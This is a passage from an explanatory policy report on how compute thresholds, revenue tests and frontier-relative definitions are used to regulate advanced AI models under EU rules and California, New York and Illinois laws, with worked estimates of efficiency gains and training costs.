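The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which would reach it in slightly more than two passes through the same data. The small version would have needed more than 15 passes to reach even 10^23, so it probably fails both parts of the Commission's test for general-purpose models. The larger versions are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests.

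It is also uncertain whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to be a missed equivalent. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and did not test them by experiment. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the risk of an attack, partly because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. EvolutionaryScale also removed data on viruses and toxins before training the open version, which should make that version less useful for weapons, though someone with the right data could try to restore the ability.

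Still, a future protein model could be much more dangerous than ESM3, and as long as it produced no human language, its developer would have no duty under these rules to assess that danger. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 and rewrite its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one field. That would be quick, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. An amendment that lets the Commission designate any model with dangerous capabilities, general-purpose or not, would have a firmer legal basis. Qureshi and colleagues call this route lengthy, but the Digital Omnibus took only about eight months from proposal to law.

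## How well training compute still tracks the risk of AI models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are generally more dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why this might be true. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data, and models with lower loss usually perform better on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or it goes wrong, partly because people rely on it for more.

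The link between compute and loss is the strongest part of this argument, because loss falls quite predictably as compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Loss predicts performance on any particular task less reliably, since that performance can jump suddenly or even get worse as loss improves. The risk a capability creates also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

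These errors compound. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.6 between capability and risk, where 1 is a perfect match. In a simple linear model where each quantity depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply, so the correlation between compute and risk is about 0.43. Nobody has measured these correlations, but the example shows how a proxy can be useful and still misclassify many individual models. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

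### Why use it anyway

Training compute has practical advantages that better measures of risk lack. A developer has to plan a large training run in advance, so a regulator can ask for protection against theft before the model exists. Cloud companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or designs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) adds that compute is an objective measure and that no developer can train a model without it.

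A compute threshold also exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These estimates rest on optimistic assumptions and exclude staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

Both papers recommend the threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. American environmental officials similarly check a contaminant's concentration before deciding whether to study a site more closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without such a filter every new model would need expensive safety tests, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not.

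If the threshold is only a filter, missing a dangerous model is much worse than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model may get no official attention at all, while the harmless one only means some paperwork and testing for its developer. The case for using compute as a filter therefore depends mostly on how many dangerous models it misses.

### Hooker's objections in 2024

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a prominent critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Ansari quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker thought fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, partly because developers could improve a model's performance without using more training compute.

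Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the threshold's role as a filter. They agreed that the link between compute and risk could weaken, but expected this to happen gradually. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 percent.

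Hooker was right that the relationship between training compute and risk would change quickly. The later stages of training have become much more important, and so has the computation that models use after release. It is harder to say whether compute thresholds fail to reduce risk, because they have had little chance to work. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order that required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Commission could not fine developers under the EU's rules until August 2026.

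### More models above the threshold

When Heim and Koessler wrote, only one developer with a model available in the EU had reported using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, though outside estimates added a few others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has since identified 33 models above that level in a list that runs to mid-2025, and it could not rule out 22 more.

Epoch rates only nine of these 33 estimates as high-precision, because many companies no longer publish enough information to calculate training compute directly. In some of those cases, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below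 it.

This weakens the claim that outsiders can check training compute. A regulator with access to cloud companies' records might be able to, but the public often can't. Compute estimates based on test scores also can't serve as evidence that compute tracks capability, since they rely on the assumption that it does.

Two forecasts estimate how quickly the number of AI models above compute thresholds will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that the compute available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year and divides it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) starts from investment in the largest training runs and considers slow, central and fast scenarios.

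| Forecast | Threshold in FLOP | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch's central estimate grew at a steady rate between its two dates, it would reach about 118 models at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Neither forecast gives the number of models that the EU will regulate, because some companies won't sell their models in Europe and the data leave out many less prominent models. Both forecasts also depend on developers continuing to make their largest training runs much larger.

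As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will catch more models that are no longer near the frontier. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported for the recent past, the largest run will use about ten times as much compute as the record run of 20 months earlier. Computation per dollar has also doubled about every 2.1 years, so a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026. More small companies can therefore afford to cross the threshold.

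### Capabilities that slip below it

Better training methods push the other way, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. Let g be the yearly gain in efficiency, so that g = 3 means the same result takes a third of the computation after a year. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^24 after this many months:

12 × log 10 ÷ log g

Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60, which gives very different results:

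| Yearly efficiency gain | Months until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how much computation it takes to reach a given loss in pre-training. Others compare finished models on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, whose scores also reflect later training. Comparing finished models tends to give higher figures. Some of that extra gain is real, but some may come from developers training their models for the tests.

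Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which models are compared. One can follow the leading developers, or look for the model that matches an earlier leader with the least training compute. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know what is possible and can learn from the leader's published methods and outputs. Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with Kimi K2, which came out a year later, suggests that compute efficiency improved at least 13-fold, although this is the kind of pair one would pick to show a large gain.

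Poor data can widen the range further. Suppose the true gain between two models a year apart is sixfold. If a researcher underestimates the newer model's compute by a factor of 2.2, the gain appears to be 13-fold. If the researcher overestimates it by the same factor, the gain appears to be 2.7-fold. Very high rates are also unlikely to last. At 60-fold a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP would need less than 10^20 within three years, which a single modern chip could perform in a few days.

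How quickly other developers can catch up matters most for a legal threshold, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous whether its developer was the first or the tenth to build one. The lowest estimate is therefore probably too reassuring. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Rising efficiency undermines the second condition even if every developer reports honestly.

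Compute is an even weaker guide to the risk of specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler noted that these models need roughly a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. The evidence for scaling laws in biology was also limited. A lower threshold for biological models would catch more of them, but it could still be a poor way to identify the dangerous ones.

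### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a pre-trained model problems to solve and adjusts it so that successful approaches become more likely. This method works well for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. A model may attempt each problem many times, so the training can require a lot of computation.

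Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model then makes a billion attempts at problems, each 6,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it, this stage takes:

8 × (100 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Post-training used 80 percent as much computation as pre-training, far more than the 1 percent that Heim and Koessler considered typical. If only pre-training counted, as they advise, the model would be well below 10^25 operations. The EU counts both stages, which puts the model slightly above that threshold.

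Even total training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capabilities, because the same amount of computation may improve a model much more in one stage of training than in another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points to cases where a little extra training taught models to reason at length and greatly improved their performance. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes o1 but neither DeepSeek model.

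Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out later and was more capable. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it more productive to spend compute on reinforcement learning for a smaller model than on another huge pre-training run. OpenAI hasn't published the totals, so the comparison is an informed estimate. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again with later models.

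If Epoch AI is right, ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would put them in the wrong order. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably still cover both. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 could have used much less and still exceeded the threshold. A threshold set well below the compute of the largest training runs can work as a filter even when compute is a poor guide to which leading model is more dangerous.

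### Inference compute and distillation

A trained model can also do better by using more computation on each task. It can reason at length before answering, or try the same problem several times. If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90 percent

Extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the successful one. They are therefore more useful for writing a program, which people can run and check, than for giving advice that people could test only in a laboratory. In practice, attempts also often fail for the same reason, which limits the benefit of making more.

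Because of this trade-off, training compute alone no longer determines what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers once may take only 10^24 when the model uses much more inference compute. This ratio is a possible value rather than a measured one, and it surely varies by task.

The extra computation for one task is tiny compared with training. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP to generate 10 million tokens, one five-millionth of the EU threshold. Someone who could not afford to train an advanced model can therefore buy better performance from an existing one. A test that allows the model little computation per task may underestimate what that person could do with it.

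Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and risk. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reviews evidence that small models learn to reason better and with less compute from a large model's worked solutions than from their own reinforcement learning. The EU's count of the small model's training compute leaves out the large model's training, so the small model can stay far below the threshold.

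But a distilled model needs a capable model to learn from. If the large model crossed the threshold, its developer should already have tested it, and the regulator should know what it can do before anyone distills it into smaller models. This supports Transformer's argument that compute thresholds are best at catching a dangerous capability when it first appears, though they are much worse at tracking its spread.

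### Efficiency and gaming

Legal scholars, including Pistillo and colleagues, have identified ways a developer could stay under a compute threshold, but most of the downward drift in training compute comes from developers wanting to save money. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) contrasts computation with the size of a bank. Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stays small to avoid a rule gives up growth, whereas AI developers want to spend less on computation whether or not there is a rule.

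A developer that trains for less time with the same methods gets a weaker AI model. This makes k in the bunching model high, as Heim and Koessler argue, and the AI model's risk should fall too. But a better training method reduces training compute without weakening the AI model, and it saves the developer money.

A capable model can fall below a compute threshold because its developer deliberately evaded the threshold or because the developer found a way to train with less compute. The two cases can look the same to a regulator, but a ban on deliberate evasion, like the American ban on splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting, would not apply to the second.

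There is also no good evidence of bunching below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's list leaves out models that it believes are below the threshold, and its rougher estimates could easily put a model on the wrong side.

### Updating the number

Legislators in both the EU and the United States expected to revise their thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommended a review at least every couple of months. That is probably too often for an agency that must consult the public, but a deadline helps. In a survey cited by Pistillo and colleagues, American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval.

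Deciding whether to raise or lower the compute threshold is harder than deciding when to change it. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering models of the same capability. But if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, keeping the threshold at the same ratio to them would mean raising it to 1.6 × 10^26 over the same period, which is 144 times the lower figure.

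Hyperdimensional objected both to raising the compute threshold and to leaving it alone. A rising threshold would soon cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reached the same capabilities below it. A fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry. Both objections are sound, except that the first overlooks one benefit of regulating the largest companies, which is that officials can check whether their tests are any good.

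Transformer proposed raising the threshold whenever tests of the latest models found nothing dangerous. But such results go out of date as training methods improve. Suppose models trained with 10^26 FLOP prove harmless this year. If training efficiency triples each year, the same amount of computation in two years would achieve what would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The earlier tests would be weak evidence about those new models, so a higher threshold would need to expire unless new tests supported it.

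Regulators could also leave a safety margin for improvements made after training. Pistillo and colleagues report that such improvements can be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A threshold meant to catch every model that could eventually match one trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to be between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold falls within that range, but the margin shrinks as pre-training becomes more efficient.

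Another option is to adjust compute for efficiency gains, as economists adjust prices for inflation. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed with the methods of a chosen base year. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP two years after the base year counts as 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, but a sixfold yearly gain raises the figure to 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. Until researchers agree on the rate, developers could dispute almost any result. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute for this reason, although they thought companies could use it internally.

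### A threshold that follows the largest run

A threshold could instead move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their central forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around those numbers. The approach also suits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

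However, models with dangerous capabilities would fall below a rising threshold sooner. Suppose a capability first appears in the largest model, when the threshold is a tenth of that model's training compute. If training efficiency triples each year and the threshold stays fixed, a new model could have the same capability below the threshold after 25 months. If the threshold also quadruples each year, this could happen after only 11 months, because the compute needed for the capability falls 12-fold a year relative to the threshold.

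If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, one company could also change other companies' duties. With a record of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A rival that trained a model with 5 × 10^27 would raise it to 5 × 10^26, and most of the models previously covered would drop out without becoming safer. The global bank score has a similar weakness, since one bank's growth lowers the other banks' shares of the total. Bank regulators know the totals, but AI regulators might have to rely on an estimate of the compute used in a secret training run.

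A moving threshold could work for new notifications if models already covered stayed covered. That would protect against sudden jumps, but new models with old capabilities would still not be covered. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should keep the power to adjust even an automatic threshold, which would help in those cases if officials noticed them in time.

### Rules for inference

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance, since developers can trade training compute for it and vice versa. A legislator would first have to decide whether to count the compute used for one task or for all of a model's users.

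Inference compute per task tracks capability more closely, but customers can change it after release by paying for longer reasoning or more attempts. Total inference compute mostly reflects a model's popularity. A harmless translation service with 100 million users could use far more compute than a dangerous model with a few hundred users. The total would help estimate how widely a failure could spread, much as user counts do in the EU's platform laws. Neither figure is known before release, so an inference threshold would lose one of the main advantages of training compute.

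A simpler fix is to test models with generous inference budgets. Heim and Koessler already recommended that tests use the techniques available for improving a model after pre-training, so that the results reflect the best the model can do. The regulator would still use training compute to decide which models to test, without assuming that customers will use them only in their basic form. This doesn't help with capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

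Regulators could also put duties on the companies that run models for others. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Cloud companies, for example, could check who their customers are and keep records of heavy use, as banks do. But Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a government with strong technical skills that runs models itself. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, although a second person who reassessed seven gave the same rating for five.

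Such monitoring would intrude much more on privacy than a report about a training run, because it could involve individual customers' requests. It would also miss people who download a model and run it on their own computers. Distillation makes that easier by fitting more capability into small models, so rules for cloud companies would be least effective for many of the same models that a training threshold misses.

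## US state laws that combine training compute with developer revenue

California, New York and Illinois regulate advanced AI models with two thresholds. Each state's law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test is an entity threshold, meaning that it is based on the company instead of the product.

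### From a federal order to three state laws

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold in an October 2023 executive order. Developers of models above it had to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of the protein model ESM3, at about 10^24 FLOP, was above the biological threshold but far below the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California legislators later used the same general threshold (DLA Piper, 2025) but did not set a separate one for biological models.

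California legislators first tried a training-compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics objected that the price of computation keeps falling, so the bill would eventually cover ordinary models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million.

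A cost test raises the compute threshold automatically as prices fall. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the same money would have paid for about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The higher threshold would have exempted many cheap training runs, but because training was also becoming more efficient, it would have exempted more capable models too.

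Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The evidence for this is weak for the protein model ESM3 but better for small general models. OpenAI released o1-mini the same month as the veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, and they think it almost certainly fell outside the bill's definition of a covered model.

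A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does not address his own objection because it keeps the 10^26 threshold and covers only general models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law. SB 53 is still easier to defend than SB 1047, because it mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

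New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose computation cost more than $100 million. According to JD Supra, it also covered models distilled from them if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. That clause, which SB 53 lacks, addressed the distillation gap in the EU rules. At the 2024 price, a distilled model would have needed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach $5 million.

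According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

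Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit. Large developers must pay an independent third party to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final act does not require them.

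| Measure | Thresholds | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training runs and safety tests to the government | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Safety plan, reasonable care to prevent disasters | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 |
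| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Amended March 2026, in force January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | Signed July 2026, in force January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The measures also differ in who may revise the definitions. Biden's order left that to the Commerce Department, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change which developers it covered. Legislators instead required the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can act on them. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, according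 to Davis Wright Tremaine, but that does not necessarily include changing a threshold written into the act.

### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot leave the category by switching from one to the other.

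Every frontier developer has a few basic duties:

- publish a short report on each new frontier model, with its intended uses and any restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the relevant authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation.

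A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models. The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

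The revenue test therefore excludes start-ups, research institutes and other organisations that can pay for a very large training run but earn little. This is partly justified, because a company with few customers may lack the staff to run a full compliance programme, and its model may reach fewer people. The test also keeps the laws from covering more small companies as falling prices let them cross 10^26 FLOP. But a developer's revenue is a poor indicator of how much damage a single user could do with its model.

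The revenue test also lags behind a developer's growth. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million in 2025, releases a model above the compute threshold in February 2026 and earns $3 billion that year. Its full duties begin in January 2027, almost eleven months after the release. Silicon Valley Bank benefited from a similar delay.

A developer can avoid the full duties by staying below either threshold, as lenders did under the 2007 payday loan rule and Nvidia did under the 2022 chip rule. Giving up revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework would be expensive, so k in the bunching model is high for the revenue threshold. Developers are more likely to stay below the compute threshold, since they already want to reduce training compute.

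### Three developers under SB 53

A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained on 3 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed both thresholds and have all the duties. The maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its revenue, so the company may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

A second company has $80 million in revenue and a model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The computation would have cost about $105 million at the 2024 price, which investors could easily provide. This company must publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks. SB 53 sets no civil penalty if the company fails to report an incident, but an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue.

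A third company also has $2 billion in revenue, but it trained its best model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model may be as capable as the first company's, and its training compute is six times the EU threshold. But the company is not a frontier developer under SB 53, so it has no duties under that law.

If the third company then trains another model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a large frontier developer, but the duties to publish reports and disclose incidents apply only to the new model. The whistleblower rules, however, protect safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's general models, including the one below the compute threshold.

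### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan published their paper less than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Ball had already criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional. They propose regulating any developer that spent more than, for example, $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules could then cover all of the developer's risky activities, whatever the size of its individual models.

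Part of their argument is that training compute is hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so legislators must decide whether to count the repeated work. Future models might keep learning after release, which would make training hard to separate from use. An AI model might also produce a better design for its successor, which could then need much less computation. It is unclear whether any of the first model's training should count towards the second. If states answer such questions differently, one state's law could cover a model that another's does not. The European Commission has answered some of them in its guidelines, so the difficulty can be managed, but the answers will need frequent revision.

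Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security. One of the company's models might be good at carrying out long tasks but lack dangerous biological knowledge that a weaker model has. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but someone could use them together, and a rule applied to each model separately could miss the combined danger.

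A company-level rule can also avoid having to define a new model. The company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found and notify officials before a major decision such as a big release. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-level threshold to need fewer updates because the leading companies change more slowly than their products.

SB 53 already imposes some company-wide duties by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal use, protection against theft and the company's own governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that combines a model-based threshold with company-wide duties as a possible intermediate step. Their own proposal differs from SB 53 mainly in which companies it covers. A rich company whose largest model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under SB 53, but would have them under the proposal if it spent over $1 billion on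 AI research.

Spending is also a better measure than revenue for start-ups, which can spend billions of dollars before they sell anything. A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this possibility, but argue that courts already have ways to look past such arrangements and that the split would be obvious because only a few companies are near the frontier.

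That reply does not cover relabelling inside one company. A developer that spends $1.1 billion on AI research could reclassify $150 million of it as product engineering and report $950 million. The work would stay the same, so k would be close to zero. An auditor could challenge the classification, but many engineers work on both research and products, so the dispute could be hard to settle.

### The California report on thresholds

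When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise the state. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), describes four kinds of threshold. They are based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (such as its training compute), the model's test results, or the model's impact (such as its number of users).

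Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the measure that best fits the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to spare small businesses, staff numbers or revenue may be suitable. If it is to prevent misuse, tests of dangerous abilities fit better. They also consider how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know compute early, whereas test results come only after training and user numbers only after release. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it does not. They cite an earlier AI law in New York as an example.

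Ball and Ramakrishnan caution against general measures of company size, which could miss a small company with an influential model, as DeepSeek showed, and include a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 excludes such huge companies because a company must first cross the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes them by counting only spending on advanced AI, but both approaches could still miss the small company.

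Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. SB 53 also starts with compute, but then considers the company's revenue instead of looking more closely at the model. A company that passes the compute test and fails the revenue test gets less attention, even if its model is more dangerous than its larger competitors' models. The revenue test does not help officials find dangerous models, though it may be a fair way to limit the cost to small firms.

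The report did influence the yearly review in SB 53. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can know early that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely follow the three practical questions in the report. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a way to replace the metric. The department can recommend a replacement, but adopting it would require a new law.

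### Affiliates and investors

SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if its parent company has revenue of $100 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines affiliates in the same words. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich company from avoiding the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, much as American bank thresholds cover a whole banking group.

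The rule depends on control, though, and a company can pay for a training run without controlling the developer. For example, a cloud company might buy 30 percent of a start-up and give it $3 billion of computing time, while other shareholders choose the directors. If that stake does not amount to control, the cloud company's revenue does not count, and the start-up may have only the basic duties. A threshold on the start-up's own research spending would cover it if the donated computing time counts as spending.

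SB 53 is less clear about affiliates that share a training run. One subsidiary might train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and pass it to another, which adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold because the count includes the original training. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has itself used enough computation, and it mentions affiliates only in the revenue test. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a company that divided a run to stay below the threshold, but a clause combining affiliates' computation would remove the ambiguity.

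### An open-weight model from a small company

Suppose a company with $100 million in revenue releases a very capable open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The model was trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as the estimate for GLM-5 and a fourteenth of the state threshold. None of the three state laws would cover the company, even without the revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion on research.

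They accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, since the newest dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

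How much this helps depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available to download in May. If the closed model's developer has to publish its risk assessment, hospitals, banks and governments have about four months to prepare, which is useful but too short for most legislatures to change a law.

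The estimate is an average for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster if it is easy to distil, or more slowly if it depends on data few developers have. Once an open model is available, its developer cannot recall the copies. State officials would also find it hard to enforce any duties against a small foreign company, even though, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the New York act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

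### Definitions relative to the frontier

A law could instead cover every model that is close enough to the best one, however its developer trained it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses a similar definition, under which a model must outperform every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. An open model four months behind the leader would qualify under either definition, even if a small company trained it cheaply. (Brundage and colleagues themselves concentrate on auditing closed models, because open ones raise different problems.)

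Suppose the best model scores 160 on an index of general ability, and the best score has been rising by 12 points a year. The threshold is the best score from a year earlier, 148. An open model four months behind the best scores 156, so it is in the category. If nobody modifies the model, it leaves the category eight months later, when the threshold passes 156. It is no less dangerous then, though better models have replaced it at the frontier.

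The threshold also depends on the rate of progress. If the best score had risen by only 3 points in the past year, the threshold would be 157 and the same open model would fall below it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems in the category, while faster progress would bring in more. They also note that a specialised model can be dangerous despite poor general scores, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks to cover such cases.

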